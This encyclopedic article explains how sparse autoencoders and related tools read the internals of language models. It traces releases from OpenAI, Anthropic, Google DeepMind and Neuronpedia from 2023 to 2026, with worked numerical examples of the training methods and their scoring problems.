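# Open interpretability tools released by AI labs with nonprofit partners, 2023–2026

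## How researchers look inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as the text it produces. Since 2023, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published tools and trained components for this work, many of them available through Neuronpedia, an open-source website run by the nonprofit Decode Research. In 2023, OpenAI published a method for using one language model to explain the neurons of another. Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, two collections of trained components for reading the company's Gemma models. In 2025, Anthropic published circuit-tracer, which draws a diagram of the steps behind a single predicted word. In 2026, it published natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal states into English, and the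 Jacobian lens, which shows the words that an internal state pushes the model towards saying.

A visitor to Neuronpedia can run a sentence through an openly available model and see which features respond most strongly. A feature is, roughly, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with one concept. Wu (2024), in *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, ran this kind of query in a notebook on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using a file that Neuronpedia also hosts. The prompt was "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?"

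The file defines 16,384 features. Between 47 and 93 of them had a value above 1 on each word or word piece of the question, compared with 7,017 on the marker that opens every input. Feature 10004, which Wu identifies with time travel, had the highest value on three consecutive pieces: "using", "a" and the first half of "wormhole". The words "using" and "a" don't suggest time travel on their own, so the feature was responding to the sentence up to that point.

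### What the model computes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the list and adds it back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

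A layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, which is how "time" and "travel" could affect the numbers at "using". The MLP works on each token separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then adds a weighted mix of the neurons' values to the residual stream.

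An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers can record activations from the residual stream, the MLP or the attention heads, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presents all three as options. Wu's activations came from the residual stream after layer 20.

### Why single neurons disappointed

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) recounts, but most neurons did not. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Because it responds to several unrelated things, researchers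 can't tell much from its activity about which one is present.

One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. This works only if few concepts are present at once, because cat and chair together would activate all three neurons, which would also indicate bread. Language seems to meet that condition. In Google DeepMind's example, relativity matters to a question about Einstein and eggs matter to an omelette recipe, but the same text rarely involves both.

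Anthropic's team tried to prevent this mixing by training models to use very few neurons at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds, even without superposition.

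So they left the model as it was and looked for better units inside it. If an activation is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a neuron is just one of the axes, and nothing obliges a concept to lie along an axis. A feature is a direction in that space, any direction, meant to stand for one concept. (How unreadable neurons really are came back into dispute in 2026.)

### The sparse autoencoder

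Finding the directions is the job of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on activations recorded from a finished model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a much larger set. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation **x** into a list of feature values **f**, and the decoder turns those values back into an approximate activation:

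$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here W_e and W_d are tables of learned weights, and **b**_e and **b**_d are learned offsets called biases. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over the recorded activations:

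$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original and the copy. The right-hand term adds up the feature values and multiplies the total by a constant λ, which penalizes the autoencoder for using features. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over hundreds of features, producing a good copy that explains nothing.

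Suppose an activation has only two numbers, **x** = (2, 2), and there are four features with invented meanings. The encoder uses the same four directions as the decoder, **b**_d is zero, and every feature has an encoder bias of −0.5. The match between **x** and a direction is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

| Feature | Direction | Match with x | After the bias | Feature value |
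|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time travel | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dogs | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.8 | −3.3 | 0 |
| Law | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |

Only the time travel feature remains. The reconstruction is 2.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.38, 1.84), which differs from the original by 0.62 and 0.16, so the squared error is 0.62² + 0.16² = 0.41. We couldn't have identified time travel from either neuron alone, because the first is positive for both time travel and dogs, and the second is positive for both time travel and law.

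With the biases at zero, the feature values would be 2.8 for time travel and 0.4 for dogs, and the copy would be perfect. At λ = 1, that perfect copy has a loss of 3.2, against 0.41 + 2.3 = 2.71 for the one-feature version, so training favors the one-feature version. At λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.32 and 0.64, so training favors the perfect copy. The number of features that appear on a token therefore depends partly on the λ researchers choose. The bias that removed the dogs feature also cut time travel from 2.8 to 2.3, a known weakness of the plain design. Google DeepMind's later JumpReLU version addresses this by switching off weak features without shrinking strong ones.

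Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer, and most closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 features. The method needs no labelled data, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that it takes orders of magnitude less computation than training the original model.

The Anthropic results were the main reason for the enthusiasm that followed. One author rated features and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it represented, and the median feature scored 12. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When the team randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the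 shuffled model, they got many features for single tokens and others they could not interpret. The clear features in the original model therefore depended partly on what it had learned.

It is less clear how much of the model the features capture. Bricken and colleagues replaced the real MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and found that the model kept 79% of the predictive benefit it got from that layer. With their largest dictionary, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. They advise caution with these figures because they expect a long tail of rare features, where each further gain takes more features than the last.

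Researchers also choose the number of features. With 512, one feature covered base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, three features did: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. All three are sensible, but if concepts split more finely whenever someone enlarges the dictionary, it is hard to regard the dictionary as an inventory of what the model contains. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

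### Labelling and steering

An autoencoder produces numbered directions without names, so someone has to read the text on which feature 10004 is active and decide that it concerns time travel. With thousands or millions of features, this is usually done by another language model, which is shown examples of text on which a feature is active and asked for a short description. Bricken and colleagues checked descriptions by giving them to Claude, Anthropic's own model, having it predict each feature's activity on new text, and comparing the predictions with the real values. Features scored well above neurons. For a Neuronpedia feature at layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, three labelling models wrote "references to time travel concepts and their implications", "time travel or alternate realities" and "time and space travel". These labels agree on the main topic but differ on borderline cases, where labels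 tend to fail. Only a quarter of the tokens were Arabic when the Arabic feature was barely active, compared with 98% at high values. A label based on the strongest examples misses this, and *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, the site's launch post, gives it as the reason for letting users test any feature on their own text.

Researchers can also test a feature by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs, or removing it, and watching how the output changes. Wu added feature 10004 at a strength of 100 to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter. The answer began as an ordinary comparison of breeds, then gave the doodle's origin as "Space-travel, time-travel or a blend". Steering gives better evidence than a label because it shows that the direction affects what the model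 writes, rather than only being active on certain texts. It can also be imprecise, as in this case, where it introduced time travel into an answer about dogs. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that changes the feature's value inside the autoencoder and passes the decoder's altered copy of the activation back to the model.

### What a lab can release

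Releasing an interpretability tool can mean releasing any of several things. Wu's notebook needed three of them: the model, the autoencoder file and the code that joins them. Neuronpedia supplies the other two in the table.

| What a lab can release | Example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | SAELens, Decode Research's library for training and using SAEs | Apply the method to any model already at hand |
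| Trained artifacts | The layer-20 autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B | Skip the training, for that model and layer only |
| Labels and activation data | The three time-travel labels, with example texts | Search and compare features without running a model |
| Hosted demonstration | Neuronpedia's search and steering pages | Try new text in a browser, within the site's limits |
| Model weights | Gemma 2 2B itself | Record new activations, steer, and repeat the experiments |

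An autoencoder is of little use without a way to produce the kind of activations it was trained on, which requires the model's weights or a service that runs them. Later tools such as transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using features, and attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another, also need the underlying model.

Outside researchers are most limited when they study the labs' own commercial systems. In May 2024 Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model whose weights it does not share. Outsiders could read the examples Anthropic chose to show, but they could not run a new sentence through the autoencoder to test a label, measure the reconstruction error, or repeat a steering experiment, because customers of a closed model receive its text but not its activations.

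Independent researchers therefore instead study open-weight models such as Gemma, Llama or Qwen, whose parameters anyone can download. Their findings apply to Claude or GPT only to the extent that the models share the same features. Bricken and colleagues found some evidence that different models do share features. A second copy of their small model had its own Arabic feature, and its activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original. But those two models had the same architecture and training set and differed only in their random starting numbers, so they were much more alike than Gemma 2 2B and a commercial Claude.

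## 2023 to mid-2024: OpenAI's neuron explanations and the founding of Neuronpedia

OpenAI's first release in this field covered GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, so it avoided the problem of closed models. In May 2023, some months before Anthropic published its work on features, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the model's 307,200 neurons. Researchers had previously labelled neurons by hand, but OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The team also developed a way to grade the descriptions without a human reader, and other groups kept using it long after they had lost interest in GPT-2 XL.

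### Explaining, simulating and scoring a neuron

The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and kept the ones on which each neuron was most active, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). The team then gave GPT-4 some of these excerpts, with the neuron's value on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the neuron. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 received five excerpts of 64 tokens each. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of neuron 131 in layer 5, which was explained as responding to citations.

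GPT-4 then simulated the neuron. For this step it received only the explanation and some further text, and it predicted a value for each token. If a neuron responds to citations, the predictions should be high within "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)" and close to zero elsewhere. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

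Here a_t is the neuron's real value on token t, â_t is the prediction, and the bars mark averages over the test tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The score doesn't depend on scale, so a simulator whose predictions are all double the real values still scores 1.

Most neurons are active so rarely that a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. The team therefore reported some scores on five random excerpts and others on a "top-and-random" set, which adds five excerpts where the neuron was especially active.

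Simulated values can correlate well with a neuron's real values without working as well in their place. To test this, the team replaced a neuron's values with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL ran and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the simulation did no better than fixing the neuron at its average value. The test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation. Atkinson and Feucht report that the team found it to be a reasonable proxy.

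Most explanations scored badly, with an average of 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI counted a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with a score of 0.8 or more, but conceded that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, which OpenAI eventually wanted to interpret. Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, though GPT-4's scores rose when it had to think of counterexamples and revise its answer.

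One experiment suggested that using neurons as the unit of explanation was part of the problem. The team started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, adjusted the direction to raise its correlation with the simulated values, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain must come from optimizing for the score. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's finding later that year, by a different method, that its features were much easier to interpret than neurons.

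OpenAI released the explanations, scores and simulated values for every neuron, the excerpts with their real activations, lists of strongly connected neurons, a browser-based viewer, and code that used models available through its paid API. Outsiders could therefore check any explanation against the model it described. A copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records two later updates. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI added explanations for GPT-2 small, a smaller model in the same family, made by a slightly different method, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. On August 30, it disclosed that it had run the models with a slightly wrong version of their activation function. For GPT-2 small, the median error in a neuron's value was 0.009, though one value in a thousand was off by more than 0.17.

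### What a high score can hide

Outside researchers soon used the data to test the scores. For *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, and the researchers ran sentences containing them through GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that should have activated it. The explanations also covered only half of the text that activated the neurons in a large corpus. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence, failed to respond to Thursday in another, and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

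The explanations were far better than chance, since explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on the combined measure. But within the sample, neurons with higher GPT-4 scores did not have more accurate explanations (correlation −0.1). All 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

The makeup of the test text explains much of this. Leo Gao of the OpenAI team had found a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" gets a high score. In an invented example, the ten test excerpts contain 640 tokens, and the neuron has the value 10 on one "stop" in each of the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else. A simulator given the explanation "the word stop" predicts 10 on the same five tokens, and if the random excerpts don't contain the word, the score is a perfect 1. If one of them mentions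 a bus stop, the score falls only to 0.91. In ordinary text, where perhaps one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the score would be about 0.32.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the score depends too much on recall, meaning how much of the neuron's activity an explanation covers, and too little on whether it also covers text where the neuron is inactive. They expected the problem to grow as features became more specific. The simulator's contribution is also in doubt. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) ignored the explanations for 400 of OpenAI's neurons and predicted activity on the first five excerpts in each file, where OpenAI lists the top ones. This scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

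Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is", so if the model uses a neuron labelled "years" to represent the year, giving that neuron the value it had on a prompt about a different year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons to represent the concepts in their explanations. OpenAI had warned that its explanations describe the text on which a neuron is active, not what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to full stops would get the same explanation whether it was preparing a capital letter or counting sentences.

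### A game for labelling neurons

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had built several consumer apps, created the code repository for Neuronpedia on June 21, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. He built the site as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using OpenAI's data and code and data from Neuroscope, a collection by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. William Saunders, who had devised the simulation and scoring method at OpenAI, advised him informally. Lin also contributed features and fixes to OpenAI's public repository.

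Lin's first idea was to have the public write the neuron labels. After three weeks of work on Neuronpedia, he announced it as a word-association game. Each puzzle showed a player one neuron's highest activations as clues, and the player voted for an existing explanation or wrote a new one. The first campaign covered layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The game grew into a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop, and Lin hoped to use the players' answers to train models that explain neurons well. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

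This fits OpenAI's finding that people explain neurons better than GPT-4 does. But GPT-4's explanations were also easy to beat, since they had scored poorly on GPT-2 XL. Players could submit more than once, so some of the winning entries may have been second or third attempts.

The scoring method was a larger problem. According to Lin's fundraising page on Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, the site scored explanations by running OpenAI's simulator on the text with the highest known activations for the neuron. The scores therefore had the same bias towards broad explanations, and the site did not re-score old entries when somebody found text that activated the neuron more strongly. Players noticed the bias. In their notes on Neuronpedia, one pointed to "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another thought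 the top-scoring explanation was right only because it overgeneralized. A player who beat GPT-4 had better predicted where a neuron's highest activations fall, which is useful, but the score could not establish that the explanation held for the rest of the neuron's activity or for text that does not activate it.

### From game to research platform

Lin came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. He began to change course because of Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. Lin wrote to Bloom that he had already generated activation data for roughly the first 3,000 features at each of the 12 layers and put them on the site. Soon each of Bloom's roughly 295,000 features had its own page.

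In early 2024, Lin closed the game and rebuilt Neuronpedia for researchers who work with sparse autoencoders. Lin did the engineering and design full time, and Bloom set the overall direction. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* compares the plan to the shared databases of genes and proteins that biologists use. Lin and Bloom called themselves cautiously optimistic about sparse autoencoders and hoped that, if the technique turned out to be bad, the site would help people find out quickly.

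Neuronpedia says that its API, which lets programs fetch data from the site, dates from March 2024 and was the first for interpretability. At first, researchers could get a feature's data in a format that code can read by adding a few characters to the feature's web address. Lin asked users not to do this 100,000 times in a loop and offered to send them the whole dataset instead.

Researchers also need a way to train autoencoders, and Bloom's training code, SAELens, provided one. Lin's copy on GitHub is named "mats_sae_training", apparently after MATS, the training programme in which Bloom was then working under Nanda. The main version now belongs to Decode Research, which Bloom co-founded and describes as an infrastructure organization for AI safety research. *Decode*, the donation page for Neuronpedia and SAELens, names Ashgro Inc as the project's host. A host is an established organization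 that receives donations and handles administration so that a project does not have to set up its own charity. Bloom later left to lead a team at the UK AI Security Institute that evaluates models by examining their internals.

### OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-4 and GPT-2 small

By June 2024 OpenAI had moved from neurons to features as well. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model.

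Their design replaces the penalty on feature values with a fixed quota. The encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, which gives the method its name, TopK:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{TopK}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d)), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

In the earlier example with **x** = (2, 2), TopK with k = 1 drops the dogs feature and leaves time travel at 2.8 instead of 2.3. The copy becomes (1.68, 2.24), and the squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.16. Researchers no longer need to search for a good λ, but every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the token is, and Gao and colleagues consider that a flaw.

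Large autoencoders also waste capacity on dead features, which stop responding to any text during training. Anthropic's 34-million-feature autoencoder had only 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues started each feature with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and added a second training objective that uses dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In their largest autoencoder, only 7% of features were dead, compared with up to 90% in trials without these measures.

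By the usual measure, the autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. That measure compares replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's copy to setting them to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust the figure because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor copy looks good beside it. They preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the copy in place, which was about 10% of what GPT-4 took. OpenAI estimated in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. It added that many of the features it had found were still hard to interpret, and that it had no good way to check interpretations.

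OpenAI published the paper, the training code, a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a viewer for features from both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but not the GPT-4 autoencoder. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) hosts the released autoencoders, in sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 features.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest autoencoder | About 128,000 features | 16 million features |
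| Model weights | Public | Closed |
| Autoencoder | Anyone can download it | OpenAI kept it |
| Example texts for features | In the viewer | In the viewer |
| New text, steering, error measurements | Possible for outsiders | Possible only inside OpenAI |

Outsiders could not test GPT-4's features themselves, just as they could not test the features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. For instance, OpenAI describes one GPT-4 feature as responding to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed, but only OpenAI could check that description on new text. The 2023 release had let anyone make such checks because it covered an old public model. Together, OpenAI's two releases gave the public the research method for GPT-4 and working tools for a much smaller model.

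The team behind both releases was already losing people. Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who both worked on the paper, had left OpenAI within the previous month. By December, Atkinson and Feucht were calling the OpenAI interpretability team "departed but not forgotten".

### Neuronpedia opens its code

A shortage of labour limited Neuronpedia's progress. In early 2024 Lin wrote that he did all the coding, design, operations and support himself and worked more than 70 hours a week. Each new collaboration added work. To add AxBench, a Stanford benchmark that compares ways of steering models, Lin's team had to build a new way to search for concepts that do not come from an autoencoder, which everyone could then use. The team also had to spend time with each researcher checking that the site had implemented the method correctly.

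Lin responded by letting researchers write that part themselves. He put most new features on hold for two months, cleaned up the code and released it on March 31, 2025, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify it. The release also included more than four terabytes of data on 11 models, with over 60 million features and other concepts, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. The labelling methods on Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page include OpenAI's from 2023, which Lin had adapted to newer models.

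A researcher can now run a private copy of the site on an unpublished autoencoder, replace one component, or contribute a new tool for everyone to use. Lin wanted researchers to handle the technical side of their own methods while his team handled the interface and ran things at scale. He thought the biggest risk was that people would find the code too poorly documented to use, and he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

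## July 2024: Google DeepMind releases Gemma Scope

On July 31, 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's release, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for its own open-weight models. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and a few layers of Gemma 2 27B, where the numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) announced Gemma Scope alongside two other additions to the Gemma 2 family, the 2B model and ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers that filter harmful text. Outsiders could now run new text through autoencoders for a recent model, measure the autoencoders' errors and steer the model, whereas only OpenAI could do this with GPT-4.

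### Contents of the release

The team trained autoencoders at three locations in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. Google DeepMind counts more than 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. The team released several versions for each model, layer, location and dictionary size, for a total of over 2,000 autoencoders. These versions differ in how many features they use per token.

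| Model | Every layer, all three locations | Residual stream only, selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16K and 65K features | Layer 12: 32K, 131K, 262K and 524K; layers 5, 12 and 19: 1M |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16K and 131K features | Layer 20: 32K, 65K, 262K and 524K; layers 9, 20 and 31: 1M |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | None | Layers 10, 22 and 34: 131K |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | None | Layers 9, 20 and 31: 16K and 131K |

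Instruction-tuned models are trained further to answer users as a chatbot does. The other three rows cover base models, which only continue text. Researchers can use the many dictionary sizes at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model to study how features split as the dictionary grows, as Anthropic's base64 feature did. The release also includes one set of transcoders for the 2B model's MLP layers, which Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool later reused.

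The autoencoders vary widely in how many features they use per token. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository, which covers the 2B model's residual stream, includes 16K autoencoders at layer 2 that use an average of 13, 24, 53, 141, 142 and 304 features. To spare users the choice, Google marks the version closest to 100 as "canonical" and expects it to be reasonably useful for most tasks. On the same page, Google warns of small labelling errors and duplicate autoencoders. The versions at 141 and 142 may be one such pair.

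Google DeepMind released the autoencoders under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. Google wrote a separate licence for the Gemma 2 models. The team also published Mishax, the internal tool it had used to access Gemma 2's activations. Ecosyste.ms' *Mishax* lists the tool's licence as Apache 2.0, which is open source. The downloads that Google DeepMind lists include a notebook that shows how to load the autoencoders and another that implements the training method in two common programming frameworks, but not the recorded activations or the text that produced them.

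Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges of Neuronpedia built an interactive demonstration, which Google DeepMind presents as a beginner's introduction to interpretability. It uses one autoencoder for layer 20 of the 2B model, with 16K features, the same layer and size as in Wu's wormhole example. On average, 71 of those features are active on each token.

### JumpReLU: a separate threshold for each feature

In the plain autoencoder, a negative bias silences weak features, but it also lowers the values of strong ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature a threshold θ instead, using an activation function that other researchers had named JumpReLU in 2019. If z is the value that the encoder computes for a feature before any cut-off, then

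$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature below its threshold becomes zero, and a feature above it keeps its full value. The team also changed what training tries to minimize:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}\|_0$$

The reconstruction error on the left is the same as before. The L0 penalty on the right is λ times the number of nonzero features. The older L1 penalty added up the feature values, so an autoencoder could reduce its loss by making every value too small. Under L0, a nonzero feature adds λ to the loss whether its value is 0.6 or 60.

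In the earlier example with invented features, the activation (2, 2) matches the time travel direction at 2.8 and the dogs direction at 0.4. A second activation, (2, 1), matches them at 2.0 and 1.0. Suppose only the text behind the second activation mentions dogs, so 0.4 is noise and 1.0 is a real signal. The cooking and law features are zero on both activations.

| Encoder | Time travel and dogs on (2, 2) | Time travel and dogs on (2, 1) | Features used | Total squared error | Loss with L0 penalty, λ = 0.25 |
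|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 2.8 and 0.4 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | 2.3 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.8 and 0 | 2.0 and 1.0 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

ReLU keeps the noise unless it has a bias, which removes the noise but also subtracts 0.5 from each of the three real signals. JumpReLU removes the noise and leaves the signals unchanged. OpenAI's TopK design would do worse than JumpReLU here because it uses the same number of features on every token. With k = 1 it would miss the dogs in the second text, and with k = 2 it would keep the noise in the first.

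In this example, the best threshold is √λ, or 0.5 when λ is 0.25. Because the two directions are at right angles, dropping a feature with value v adds v² to the error and removes a penalty of λ, so the feature is worth keeping if v² is more than λ. In a real autoencoder, with thousands of directions that are not at right angles, training has to find each threshold.

Finding it is awkward, because training works by measuring how the loss changes when a parameter moves slightly. If θ moves from 0.50 to 0.51 in the example, nothing changes, because none of the values lies between those two numbers. The measured slope is zero, so the threshold would never move. Over billions of tokens, however, a few values do fall in the gap, and the average loss changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out its slope:

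$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\; p_i(\theta_i)$$

p_i(θ_i) measures how many tokens have a value right at the threshold of feature i. I_i is the reconstruction error that switching the feature off would add on such a token, and λ is the penalty it would save. In the example, I_i equals θ². At a threshold of 0.4, the bracket is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, so raising the threshold lowers the loss, and training raises the threshold. At 0.6, the bracket is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so training lowers the threshold. At 0.5, the bracket is zero and the threshold stops moving.

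During training, the team estimates this slope from the tokens whose values fall inside a narrow window around the threshold. The autoencoder computes its output with the true step, but when the program works backwards to compute slopes, it replaces the step's zero slope with a fixed number inside the window. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator. The window is 0.001 wide, on activations that the team first rescales to a standard size. A window that is too narrow contains too few tokens and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too wide biases the estimate by including tokens that are not really at the threshold.

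Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU a mild improvement over existing designs. They compared it with TopK and their own earlier Gated design by training autoencoders with 131K features at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. For a given number of active features per token, JumpReLU reconstructed the model's activations at least as accurately as TopK and more accurately than the Gated design. It also avoids the sorting that TopK needs to find the largest values.

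### The cost of covering every layer

The team saved Gemma's activations to disk and then trained the autoencoders on them. Each autoencoder saw between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens of text similar to the first Gemma models' training data. Activations for 8 billion tokens, at one location in one layer of the 9B model, take up about 100 tebibytes. The team stored about 20 pebibytes in total, which Google DeepMind compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than running the model again to regenerate them, and it let the team retrain with a different λ.

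Reading the recorded activations from disk fast enough was also a problem. An autoencoder is so much smaller than the model it studies that it processes data very quickly, and training just one on the 9B model requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team built a set of servers that read the data once and passed it to several training jobs at a time.

A well-equipped university group could train a single autoencoder. Google DeepMind reports that one with 131K features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips, and at that speed 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. But Gemma Scope has over 2,000 autoencoders. The whole project took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

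Few groups outside the companies could pay for that, and the team saw the cost as the main limit on outside research with autoencoders. Older techniques such as steering vectors cost much less. Researchers using autoencoders had mostly worked on small models or on a single layer of a larger one. One layer is enough to find a time travel feature, but not to follow how a model gets from a question to an answer, because each layer builds on the ones before it.

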